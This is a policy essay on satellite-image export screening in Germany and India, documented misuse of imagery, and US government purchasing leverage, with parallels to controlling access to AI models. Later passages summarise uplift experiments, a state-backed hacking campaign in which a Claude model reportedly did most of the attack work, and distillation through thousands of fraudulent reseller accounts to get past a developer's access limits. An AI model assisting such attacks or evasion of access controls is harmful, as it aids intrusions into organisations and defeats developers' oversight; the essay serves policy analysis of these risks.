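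- The data will go to a ground station in one of 22 listed countries, such as China, Russia or Iran, unless a friendly government or alliance runs the station.
- The image has a resolution of 2.5 m or finer and shows one of 26 listed countries and territories, including Ukraine, Syria, Mali, and Israel and the Palestinian territories.
- The image has a resolution of 1.2 m or finer, the customer will get it less than five days after capture, and the customer is not on a list of trusted recipients. The same applies to radar data between 1.2 and 2.5 m if they include phase, a property of the returning waves that analysts can use to measure height and small movements of the ground.
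- The data come from a thermal infrared sensor or one that records many narrow bands.

The second and third conditions don't apply to images of Antarctica or the far north of the Arctic.

The test uses only a description of the image, including its location, sharpness and date. Software can therefore run the test before the satellite takes the picture, and the seller never has to show the image to officials.

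Members of parliament had asked whether a company's staff could judge if a customer was respectable. Schmidt-Tedd and Papperitz replied that staff would not need to, because the law gives sellers no discretion. Sellers only check whether fixed criteria apply, and the test leans towards calling an order sensitive when there is doubt.

The first step therefore depends less on who the individual customer is than the identity check suggests. The trusted list contains only the national military, intelligence and police agencies of NATO and EU members and four other countries, plus people those agencies authorise to order for them. A university, an aid organisation and an arms dealer all count as ordinary customers. Their reasons for wanting an image matter only if the order reaches the authorities.

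### One order through the check

Suppose a Dutch aid organisation wants a radar image of floods in Mozambique, with 1 m resolution, delivered to its office in Utrecht the next day. The order is sensitive even though Mozambique is not on any of the lists, because the image is sharper than 1.2 m, it will arrive within five days, and the organisation is not a trusted recipient. Changing one or two of these details can change the result.

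| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 m image of Mozambique, next day, for the aid organisation | sensitive |
| the same image, five days after capture | released |
| 2 m image without phase data, next day | released |
| 1 m image, next day, for the Dutch army | released |
| 1 m image of South Sudan, for the aid organisation or the Dutch army, at any time | sensitive |
| 3 m image of South Sudan, next day, for the aid organisation | released |

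The organisation would probably take the 2 m image, which shows the extent of a flood well enough. If it needed to see which small bridges were still standing, it would have to ask the seller to apply for a permit. Under a blanket cap of 1.2 m, nobody could have bought the sharper image, not even the Dutch army or a researcher willing to wait a week.

South Sudan is on the list of sensitive areas, and for those areas a delay does not remove the need for a permit. An archaeologist needs one even for a ten-year-old image of Syria with 2 m resolution. The old American limit on images of Israel had the same fault.

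### Permits and costs

If an order is sensitive, the seller can refuse it or apply for a permit from BAFA, the federal export control office. BAFA should decide within a month. It must grant the permit if the sale would not endanger Germany's vital security interests, disturb peace between nations or seriously damage foreign relations. It can also attach conditions, such as a lower resolution, a delay or the removal of certain places from the image.

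A month is too long to wait for images during a flood. But BAFA can give a seller a collective permit, normally for no more than three years, to fill repeated sensitive orders of the same kind from one customer. An aid organisation that expects to need sharp images could ask its seller to apply for this permit before the next disaster.

The criteria for the first step are public, but Schneider and Stahl (2021), in *National Data Security Policy for Space-Based Remote Sensing Systems*, describe BAFA's criteria for the second as internal and probably classified. A seller can predict whether an order will need a permit but has less basis for predicting whether it will get one.

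If BAFA refuses, it must give the seller its reasons, and the seller can object and then go to court. But when a seller drops an order after the automatic test, German law treats this as an ordinary business decision, so the seller does not have to give the customer a reason and the customer cannot appeal.

Sellers pay for running the test and keeping the records, work that the DLR officials expected to fit into the normal paperwork for an order. BAFA charges fees to cover its own costs. A seller that skips the test or gets it wrong risks a fine of up to €50,000. A deliberate violation that could seriously endanger German security is punishable by up to five years in prison.

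### India's thresholds from 2001 to 2023

India built its rules around a resolution threshold. Under the Remote Sensing Data Policy of 2001, anyone could buy images with pixels of 5.8 m or larger, which was the resolution of the sharpest camera on India's main imaging satellites of the 1990s. Officials screened sharper images to exclude sensitive sites. A single government agency, now called the National Remote Sensing Centre, distributed the images, including those from foreign satellites.

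A 2011 policy lowered the threshold to 1 m. India's own Cartosat-2 satellite had been taking sharper images than that since 2007, and the government wanted wider use of satellite data in development work.

For images sharper than 1 m, the customer's identity mattered more in India than it does in the German test. Government departments and public universities needed no further clearance. Private companies needed none if a government agency recommended their projects. Other customers, including foreigners and online map services, had to apply to an interagency committee. The committee also decided on every request for images of a sensitive area, whoever made it.

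A recommendation makes it easy to check a customer's purpose, because an agency that already knows the project vouches for it. But it favours companies with official contacts. A journalist investigating illegal mining might struggle to find an agency willing to help.

In February 2021 India's Department of Science and Technology issued guidelines on maps and other geospatial data, including satellite data. Indian companies and institutions no longer needed approval in advance and could certify their own compliance instead. The government argued that it made little sense to restrict data that anyone could already get abroad, and that the old permits had held back Indian companies.

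The guidelines kept a 1 m threshold for foreign companies, but it applied to positional accuracy, not pixel size. A foreign company could license more accurate data from an Indian company only to serve customers in India. It had to use the data through an interface that kept the data off its own servers, and it could not resell the data. These terms are close to structured access for AI models.

The Indian Space Policy of April 2023 made images from government satellites free to everyone at a resolution of 5 m or coarser. Government bodies also get sharper images free, while private customers pay for them. The 5 m line therefore determines pricing and does not restore the stricter security threshold of 2001. A separate agency, IN-SPACe, authorises private companies' space activities.

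### How well the systems worked

Neither government appears to have published how many orders it screened, how many it refused or how long customers waited. For Germany, Schneider and Stahl say only that most orders are usually not sensitive, though this depends on the seller's customers, and that officials refuse a small share of permit requests. Both work for the German Space Agency, part of DLR, which operates TerraSAR-X and its twin satellite.

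Any judgment of the system depends heavily on the missing numbers. At 100 orders a day, BAFA would have about 1,800 possible cases a year if 5 per cent of orders were sensitive and about 18,000 if half were. A low refusal rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the automatic test stops too many harmless orders or that sellers don't apply when they expect a refusal.

In a 2021 answer to questions from members of parliament, the German government said the rules protected the country's security and needed no change (Bundesregierung, *Regulierung von Satellitenbildern*). It gave no permit figures to support this.

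Industry disagrees about the need for change. The German aerospace association, BDLI (2023), asked the government to update the rules on timing and sensitivity and to adjust or abolish the fees. According to its lobbying register entry, Lobbyregister's *Satellitendatensicherheitsgesetz* (2024), the German Space Agency was evaluating whether the law worked as intended. The entry was still listed in April 2026, and no results of the evaluation appear to be public.

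Planet Labs went further in *Satelliten-Lizenzierung in Deutschland* (2026). It called a check on every image a disproportionate burden for a company that delivers terabytes of images a day. It proposed limiting the rules to satellites with a resolution of 25 cm or finer, because at least four foreign systems already sell 30 cm images. It also proposed that the government replace the sensitivity check with a blacklist of people, organisations and countries that sellers may not supply. Planet has an interest in the outcome, since it is opening a satellite factory in Berlin and may want to license satellites in Europe.

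The five-day rule is probably a bigger problem for a company like Planet than running the check, which software can do from a few facts about each image. Under the rule, nearly every fresh image with a resolution of 1.2 m or finer is sensitive unless the customer is an allied security agency, so a business that sells daily monitoring would need permits for most of its ordinary customers.

A blacklist would remove that burden, but it stops only buyers the government already knows about, and those buyers can order through someone else. It would also give up the protection that delay provides against unknown buyers. Raising the sharpness threshold for fresh images would keep that protection while letting more orders through.

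The Act requires the ministry to consider what foreign sellers offer and to use regularly updated security assessments. Yet the ordinance has changed only twice since 2008. The second change, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Satellitendatensicherheitsverordnung* (2023), came more than nine years after the first. It replaced the lists of countries but did not change the 2.5 m threshold.

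In India, the best outside evidence is indirect: seven months after the new guidelines, American regulators still found Cartosat-3 data hard to get.

### What screening requires

Screening lets a government allow sales that a cap on resolution would forbid. When TerraSAR-X's images were about to go on sale at 25 cm, DLR said there was no fixed limit on the resolution the seller could offer, according to Geospatial World's *German imagery policy sets no hard limits on resolution*. American licences limited radar companies to 0.5 m for years. Germany had less reason to ban the product because it could refuse individual sales.

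A check on the first buyer does little if that buyer can pass the image on. The German Act covers only the first release of data and generally leaves resellers alone, so a hostile buyer could go to a reseller. The seller has to ask the customer who will handle the data, but relies on an honest answer. India dealt with this problem more directly by having buyers of its sharpest images sign agreements on how the images would be used.

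Publishing data is even harder to fit into such a system because there is no particular customer to check. The German Act requires a permit to release any high-grade data that nobody has requested. Schmidt-Tedd and Papperitz also warned that an order from Google Earth might fail the test because Google would show the images to the whole world. A screening system can serve known customers quickly, but it works against the open access that made Landsat widely used.

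A buyer might also split a suspicious order into several harmless ones. The DLR officials thought this would gain little, because images from different satellites were hard to combine and placing several orders took time. Orders to the same seller would all go through one central check. Their reasoning was reasonable in 2007, but buyers now have many more satellites to choose from, and a German seller cannot see what a customer has bought abroad.

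### The choice for AI

An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has a similar choice, which it loses once the weights are public. It can withhold a dangerous ability from everyone or judge the user and the request, as programmes for vetted users do. Screening lets a hospital's security team test its own network with a model that the developer would not offer to the public. To avoid Germany's problems, the developer should publish its criteria, answer within days and let refused users appeal.

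## How often satellite images have been misused

Every limit on satellite images is based on the assumption that the images can help people do serious harm, but there is little public evidence of how often they have. A court record shows that terrorists studied satellite images before one attack. In two wars, investigators and officials have made plausible allegations of misuse that they could not fully prove.

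### What an attacker needs to know

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed many maps and datasets from their websites. The government's mapping intelligence agency then asked RAND how much such material would help an attacker. The resulting study, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), covered nautical charts, aerial photographs and databases as well as satellite images.

The researchers first modelled a range of attacks on American sites to work out what information each would need. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices and programmes that gave out geographical data. From these they picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to reveal something sensitive about an important site.

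Fewer than 6 per cent of the datasets, or at most 37, seemed useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1 per cent, or at most six, were both useful and hard to replace, and agencies had already taken those offline or put them behind passwords. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker.

Substitutes were easy to find. The team examined more than 300 sources outside the federal government, such as companies, universities and local authorities, and often found the same information or better. For example, a federal website showed the position of an offshore platform near Santa Barbara, California, but so did a commercial nautical chart and a county map.

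An attacker choosing a target mainly needs to know where it is, which is rarely a secret. Planning the attack requires current details of the layout, guards and weak points. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a summary of the study, says attackers would probably get those details by watching the site, reading trade journals or asking people who knew how such places worked.

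Because the researchers looked for the most sensitive datasets, the share of all federal data useful to attackers was probably even lower. But they were thinking mainly of attackers in an open country, who can often walk up to a target and look at it. An army aiming missiles at a distant air base cannot do that and may need to know where the aircraft are parked that day. The study also left out what someone could learn by combining several harmless sources, which software now does quickly and cheaply.

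### Three cases

Three cases show how much the quality of the evidence varies.

| Case | Did the attackers have the images? | Did the images make a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai, 2008 | yes, according to a gunman's confession and an intelligence document | probably not much |
| Ukraine, 2022 | suspected, but nobody has identified the buyers | unknown |
| Jordan, July 2026 | yes, according to unnamed US officials | unknown, since Iran had other sources |

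#### Mumbai

On 26 November 2008, ten gunmen from the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba landed in Mumbai by boat. They killed 166 people in an attack that lasted until 29 November. Police captured one gunman, Ajmal Kasab, who later confessed to a magistrate. *Mohammed Ajmal Mohammad Amir Kasab v. State of Maharashtra*, the Supreme Court of India's 2012 judgment on his appeal, recounts the confession. Kasab said that during training, one of the planners used Google Earth on a laptop to show him and his partner the way from their landing place to the city's main railway station. The planners also used a CD and hand-drawn maps.

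This is the best-documented case of the three. The magistrate kept Kasab away from the police and gave him several days to reconsider before she took his statement. Separate evidence came in 2014, when ProPublica, working with the *New York Times* and the television series *Frontline*, described a secret British document about targets that the group's technology chief had identified with Google Earth.

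The images probably added little. An accomplice, David Headley, had scouted the targets in person and supplied videos, maps and reports. The gunmen had satellite navigation receivers, and some planned to reach their targets by taxi. The targets included two famous hotels and the railway station, all of which appear on any street map. A limit on image resolution would hardly have helped, because main roads are visible even when each pixel is several metres wide.

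#### Ukraine

In March 2024 *The Atlantic* reported that someone seemed to be ordering commercial satellite images of Ukrainian sites shortly before Russian missiles hit them. Its source, a satellite imagery specialist, had found more than 350 probable cases in the first year of the war, according to Kyiv Post. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian insider suggests Russia’s precision strikes rely on US satellite imagery* gives an example in which American companies received at least nine requests for images of an airfield near Myrhorod in the week before a strike on 2 April 2022.

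The Ukrainian research agency Molfar (2024) examined 321 Russian strikes between February and December 2022. For 277 of them (86 per cent), it found commercial satellite images of the site from the days before the strike. Molfar took this as confirmation that Russia was using the images to choose and check its targets.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Molfar counts images in suppliers' catalogues as orders, and Planet's satellites photograph almost all land every day whether or not anyone asks. Reporters, researchers and Ukraine's allies were also interested in Ukrainian airfields and arms factories. If satellites had a one-in-four chance of photographing a site each day, independent of other days and for reasons unconnected with Russia, the chance of at least one image in a given week would be 1 − 0.75⁷, or about 87 per cent. This is as high as the share Molfar found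 before the strikes.

A better test would compare the sites Russia hit with similar sites it did not hit in the same weeks. If satellites had photographed only 40 per cent of the sites that were not hit, the pattern would be hard to dismiss. Molfar describes no such comparison. *The Atlantic* showed some of its cases to Jack O'Connor, who teaches satellite image analysis at Johns Hopkins University. He thought the data fitted Ukraine's suspicions but said they could not prove a direct causal link.

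Molfar's second piece of evidence is more convincing. Its staff posed as a company from Kazakhstan, with a made-up name and email address, and asked three resellers for images of Congo, since a request for Ukraine would have looked suspicious. One reseller first said the staff could buy through a foreign company, then refused and suggested a Chinese satellite instead. Another agreed to sell images from the American company Maxar. The third offered older images from a Maxar satellite.

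Maxar said it had ended all business with Russian organisations, including resellers. Molfar's test suggests that Russian organisations could still buy Maxar's images from sellers further down the chain, but it does not show that anyone bought a fresh picture of a Ukrainian target this way.

#### Iran

The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) found in May that there was no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American supplier in the war that began that February. American companies were by then withholding images of the region to prevent such use. Iran had its own satellite images and had reportedly received others from China, along with targeting data from Russia.

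On 8 May, the US government imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies on different grounds. The U.S. State Department's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* cites MizarVision for publishing images that showed American military activity, and The Earth Eye for supplying images to Iran. The third company, Chang Guang, collected images of American and allied bases to support Iranian requests, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster.

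The charges against The Earth Eye and Chang Guang are more serious, if they are true. Articles of War's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026) distinguishes between publishing images for everyone and giving one side tailored, timely intelligence for a particular attack. Providing such intelligence can count as taking part in the fighting under the laws of war. It is unclear from the published accusations whether any image from the three companies led to a particular strike.

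MizarVision also makes it harder to separate Chinese images from Western ones, because it uses AI to analyse images from other sources. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* reports that these include images sold from Western satellites. Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* reports that on 30 January, before the war, a Chinese newspaper printed MizarVision's pictures of American forces in the Middle East. Iran could therefore have benefited from Western images without buying them from a Western company, though nobody has shown that it did.

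The strongest allegation came in September, when American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Iran had obtained sharp images from Chinese sources before its missiles hit Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan on 17 July. The strike killed three American soldiers and wounded four. According to Ynet's *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on US troops* (2026), the officials called this the clearest evidence so far that Chinese support had helped kill American troops.

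The officials did not name the suppliers or accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. China rejected the claim and asked for evidence. *US attempts to blame China for Jordan base attack* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quotes a military expert who calls the link flimsy. Both governments have an interest in how people judge the claim.

Even if the officials are right about the images, Iran may not have needed them. Analysts and former officials pointed out that Iran also had its own satellites, informants and help from Russia. The missiles hit a housing compound, and an older image could have shown where it was. A recent image would have been more useful for finding the aircraft that Iran was also trying to hit. The public evidence does not show which images Iran's planners used, or for what.

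### What independent monitoring has revealed

The benefits of satellite images are much easier to document than their misuse. In April 2022 Russia claimed that the bodies in the streets of Bucha, near Kyiv, had appeared only after its troops left. The *New York Times* compared videos of the street with Maxar images from March, which showed bodies in the same places while Russian troops still held the town. Other Maxar images showed a long trench dug for a mass grave beside a church.

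Satellite images also helped reveal the detention camps in Xinjiang, in western China, where foreign reporters could not work freely. In 2020 BuzzFeed News identified more than 260 fortified compounds built there since 2017. Its reporters started with places that the Chinese map service Baidu had blanked out, then looked at them in other companies' satellite images. In October 2025 the United Nations satellite centre estimated from commercial images that the war in Gaza had damaged about 81 per cent of all structures there.

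Early in the war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed 175 people. News organisations used satellite images to show that the United States had probably carried out the strike, which the Pentagon at first disputed. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public sources, told the Columbia Journalism Review that Planet's images were central to documenting the damage because nobody could reach the site. He thinks images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the two sides are still arguing about what happened.

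Substitutes matter for these benefits too. After American companies cut access, reporters turned to free European satellites, Airbus and pictures released by Iran. *Washington Post* reporters checked the Iranian pictures against older Planet images and free European ones. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The team did this without new Planet images, but one of the reporters said those images would have let them be more precise and fully confident that the Iranian pictures were genuine.

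### Why a simple tally misleads

Reporters publish the images they use and name the supplier, but attackers have reason to hide theirs. Evidence about attackers usually comes from a confession, a leak or an intelligence agency, and an agency may keep its evidence secret to protect its sources. A supplier may know only who first bought an image. If a restriction stops an attack, there may be no sign that anyone was planning one.

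A count of known cases could be far too low. Three known cases would imply about six in total if half of all cases become public, but about 60 if only one in 20 does. Nobody knows the real share, so the count cannot show whether misuse is rare or common.

A low count is also hard to interpret. Most sharp images have been subject to some restriction, so it could mean that the images do little harm or that the restrictions worked. Researchers could try to find out which by comparing attacks before and after a limit changed. In 2014, for example, American companies gained permission to sell images twice as sharp, and a study could look at places where no foreign company sold equally good pictures. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

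Public attention can also exaggerate the harm. Ukraine wanted suppliers to check their customers more carefully, and the United States wanted China to restrain its companies. Both had more reason to publicise suspicious cases than to look for cases where images made no difference.

The benefits of satellite images are easier to see than the harms, but also hard to measure. A story about a mass grave does not necessarily lead to a prosecution or save a life. Subtracting the known harms from the known benefits would mostly show which kind of case is easier to discover. Officials would do better to examine one kind of image and one danger at a time, as RAND did, and ask what attackers and honest users would each lose if such images were unavailable.

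### Testing the added risk of AI

Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk test requires the same kind of comparison. None of the three image cases passes it, because nobody has shown how much more the attackers could do with the images than without them.

AI researchers have an advantage here because they can run experiments. They can give one group of people a model, give another only the internet, and compare the results.

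*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is the most realistic published experiment. Between June and August 2025, it randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI models. Both groups could use the internet and attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group, a difference of about one person.

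The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. So few people completed the sequence that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on the whole process.

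Experiments with written work have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems relevant to weapons as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. In a smaller trial Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without its usual safeguards, scored 63 per cent.

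These results are compatible, because a model can explain a procedure well to someone who still lacks the practical skill to carry it out. The laboratory experiment is therefore the better guide to what a beginner could have done with AI in mid-2025, but it is a poor guide to December 2026 because models have improved a great deal since then. It is also a poor guide for trained scientists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from a model's advice.

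In cybersecurity, the best-known evidence comes from models working alone. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

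In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The company estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If that is right and human labour was the main constraint, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets as before. State-backed hackers could already break into networks, so the added risk came mainly from speed and scale. Claude sometimes invented results, which slowed the attackers down.

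Anthropic found the group because the model ran on Anthropic's servers, where the company could examine how customers were using it. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have seen the activity. Known cases of AI misuse will therefore tend to involve hosted models, even if open-weight models cause just as much harm. Comparing counts of known cases would make the best-monitored models look the most dangerous.

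### Copying a model through a paid service

Image suppliers lose control of a picture when a customer passes it on. An AI developer can lose control of its model in a similar way, even if nobody steals the weights. A competitor can collect many of the model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Developers use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but they usually forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

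In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. The companies had reached the model through services that resell access, which made the real customer as hard to identify as the buyer behind an image reseller. These figures come from Anthropic's investigation, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

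Distillation can spread an ability much further than reselling an image can. A resold image shows one place at one time, but a model trained on another model's answers can apply what it has learned to new problems. If the new model's developer publishes the weights, anyone can get a copy. The new model may also lack the original's safeguards. But it may learn only some of the original's abilities, and a high score on a few tests would not show how much it had learned. Copying a model this way also requires skilled staff and a lot of computing power, unlike forwarding an image.

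Checking each request separately will not reliably stop this kind of copying. By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, and many of those could have looked like ordinary work. A developer is more likely to spot the pattern if it compares accounts and looks for signs that they belong to the same customer. If a reseller mixes requests from many customers, the developer may also need the reseller to check who those customers are.

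## The government as buyer: Afghanistan in 2001 and Ukraine in 2025

In October 2001 the US government did not use shutter control to block images of Afghanistan, but paid a company to withhold them. In March 2025 it shut Ukraine out of a portal that supplied images the US government had already bought. It acted as a customer both times, so it did not need its licensing power. In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to use its position as a customer to change Anthropic's terms for supplying AI models, but Anthropic refused.

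### The Ikonos contract

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001. The same day, a contract took effect between the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) and Space Imaging, the owner of the Ikonos satellite. AFCEA's *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations* quotes the contract's main term, that Space Imaging "will not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else. The ban covered every Ikonos image of the region taken since 11 September.

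NIMA paid $20 per square kilometre and had to buy at least 10,000 square kilometres, according to UPI (2001). AFCEA values the contract at more than $1.9 million, but The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky* says the Pentagon paid at least $2 million a month. At $20 per square kilometre, $1.9 million would buy images of 95,000 square kilometres, or about 15 per cent of Afghanistan. The ban on other sales covered the whole country, so NIMA could keep images off the market without paying for most of them.

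NIMA renewed the month-by-month contract on 5 November and said the public would not see the images before 5 January 2002. Secrecy News (2002) reports that by late February the contract had expired and Space Imaging was offering the withheld images to all customers. The Taliban government had fallen by then, so the images came too late to inform most arguments about how the bombing was going.

NIMA had other reasons to want the images. They were unclassified, so it could share them with allies and aid groups without revealing what its spy satellites could do. Space Imaging's chief executive said that his company had proposed the deal and that the two sides had begun discussing large purchases in August, before the September 11 attacks. But NIMA could have bought priority service without banning sales to others. An unnamed NIMA spokesman said the agency had not acted "primarily to censor"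 and called the censorship "an additional benefit".

The journalist Duncan Campbell reported that officials decided on the purchase around 10 October and backdated it, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*. News organisations had just tried to buy images of Daruta, where American bombs had reportedly killed many civilians. His account conflicts with the company's, and the known terms of the contract are consistent with either.

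### Who lost access

News organisations had been buying Ikonos pictures for $500 each, according to RCFP's *U.S. military takes over satellite photos of Afghanistan* (2001). Space Imaging would have had to sell them 3,800 pictures at that price to earn $1.9 million. It also needed the money, as the American industry had not made a profit and still depended on federal purchases (Rowberg, *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, a 2002 briefing for Congress).

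Aid groups lost a possible source of help too. Ken Bacon, the president of Refugees International, cited a United Nations report of 229 pockets of displaced people in Afghanistan and said satellite images might help find the larger ones. Several aid groups asked NIMA, an agency of one side in the war, for maps and images.

Independent analysts could no longer check the Pentagon's claims against new Ikonos images, but they still had the old ones. Early in the war, the Pentagon released a video of an air strike on planes at Kabul airport. Tim Brown, an analyst at GlobalSecurity.org, found an Ikonos image from 18 months earlier that showed the same planes in the same places. He concluded that they were derelict cargo aircraft. The only new pair of images Space Imaging had released, with the Defense Department's approval, showed a precise strike on an airfield near Kandahar that left nearby homes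 undamaged.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wrote to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld to protest. It called the contract "disguised censorship" and, according to IFEX, asked him to reconsider the exclusivity clause. Space Imaging's Washington director responded to such criticism by calling the deal "a sound business transaction".

### Why buying was easier than ordering

A shutter control order would probably have led to a lawsuit, because the Radio-Television News Directors Association had promised to challenge the first one in court. Under the contract, Space Imaging had instead agreed to sell to only one customer. John Pike, the director of GlobalSecurity.org, complained that this had the same effect as shutter control but gave him and the news media no legal basis to sue.

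The contract also removed the company's reason to object. Rowberg points out that an order could have done Space Imaging severe financial harm, whereas the purchase kept it in business. The public lost access to the same images as it would have under an order. One safeguard that only the contract offers is that the government has to keep paying to maintain it.

One purchase could cover most of the market because Ikonos was the only commercial satellite supplying 1 m images. Its nearest competitors had problems that autumn.

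| Satellite | Resolution | Why it could not replace Ikonos |
|---|---|---|
| QuickBird (US) | 0.7 m | launched on 18 October, not ready until mid-January |
| EROS A1 (Israeli-led company) | 2.5 to 3 m | less sharp, and images went on sale about two weeks late |
| SPOT (France) | 10 m | the French government barred sales of images of Afghanistan |

The details about SPOT come from FlightGlobal, which also reports that Russia's only working photographic spy satellite returned its main capsule to Earth on 10 October. Campbell (2001) considered Russia the only alternative source of accurate images, but Russia had not decided whether to sell any.

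Rowberg warned in January 2002 that exclusive contracts would work less well as foreign satellites multiplied. A buyer today would need agreements with competing companies in several countries. Chinese suppliers would have little reason to accept an American contract that kept images of an American war off the market. The United States could still buy up American companies' images, but determined customers would turn to foreign suppliers.

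### Ukraine's suspended accounts

In early March 2025 President Trump stopped military aid and intelligence-sharing to push Ukraine into peace talks with Russia. On 7 March the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), as NIMA is now called, suspended Ukrainian accounts on its portal for commercial images. The portal had more than 400,000 users and was open to more than 55 partner countries, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Maxar (now Vantor) ran it for the government and supplied many of the images.

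The suspension covered only this portal. Ukraine could still buy images directly from companies, and several industry sources told Breaking Defense that the government had not stopped companies from photographing Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) later claimed that the State Department had banned American companies from supplying any satellite data to Ukraine. That is probably wrong, because Maxar had said Ukrainians could still get its images through other contracts.

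Maxar's position was that Ukraine had never been its customer for this service. In a statement on 8 March, Maxar (2025) said it had changed nothing for its direct customers and that any disruption came from "another customer's individual decision". This described the contract fairly, but the same contract left Ukraine with no agreement it could enforce against Maxar. Ukrainian users learned of the change from notices saying their accounts were blocked "due to an administrative request".

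Ukrainian soldiers noticed the loss of satellite images but coped without them. According to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025), battle software that relied on the images stopped working. An intelligence officer in Russia's Kursk region expected to lose some speed and accuracy but said the images were "not decisive". A soldier near Pokrovsk said his unit would use its own plans.

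Ukraine began to regain access on 12 March, the day after American and Ukrainian negotiators met in Saudi Arabia and the United States lifted its wider pause. The suspension lasted five days, which is too short to show what a long one would do.

A government that pays for most images of an area can also reduce the supply by ordering fewer. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in April that American radar companies had taken many images of Ukraine under US government contracts, largely thanks to a 2024 aid law. Other commercial demand was growing slowly, and executives complained that export controls held back foreign sales. If the government stopped ordering images of Ukraine, these companies might take far fewer, even without a ban.

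### Governments want their own satellites

Foreign governments were already buying more satellites before the suspension, which gave them another reason to do so. Military Aerospace's *U.S. commercial space companies tapped as foreign nations want 'sovereign' observation* (June 2025) described a boom in foreign demand for American companies' help in building national systems. Via Satellite reports that the Finnish company ICEYE sold more than 15 satellites to eight countries in six months, and links the wider rise in demand to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and to tension around Taiwan.

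At a conference in Paris in September 2026, officials and executives cited both the 2025 suspension and new American limits on images of the Middle East. Ruitenberg (2026), in *Europe’s push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market*, quotes a European Commission official on the importance of "not being reliant on solutions you don't control". The consultancy Novaspace expected the number of defence surveillance satellites to more than quadruple by 2035. Many of the people arguing for less reliance sell satellites, and Novaspace organised the conference. Satellites have also become much cheaper, so some governments would probably have bought them anyway.

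Buying a satellite does not always end a country's dependence on others for imagery. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) argues that the steps Gulf countries have taken fall short of real independence. In August 2026 Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Pakistan and Turkey, which has a satellite with 0.7 m resolution. If the Saudis get images from that satellite, they will depend on Turkey for them.

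Who operates a satellite matters more than where it is built. Planet now builds satellites in Berlin and supplies German authorities with data, according to Euronews' *Planet Labs expands Berlin satellite production for German defence and economy* (2026). But Planet is American, so a decision in Washington could still cut off a German agency that buys its images, unless the agency runs the satellites itself.

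### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

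Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to recount what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

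That label usually goes to companies suspected of links with hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Beyond ending a contract, it stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The removal order's deadline was 2 September, but on 11 September the department still expected to need until October to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

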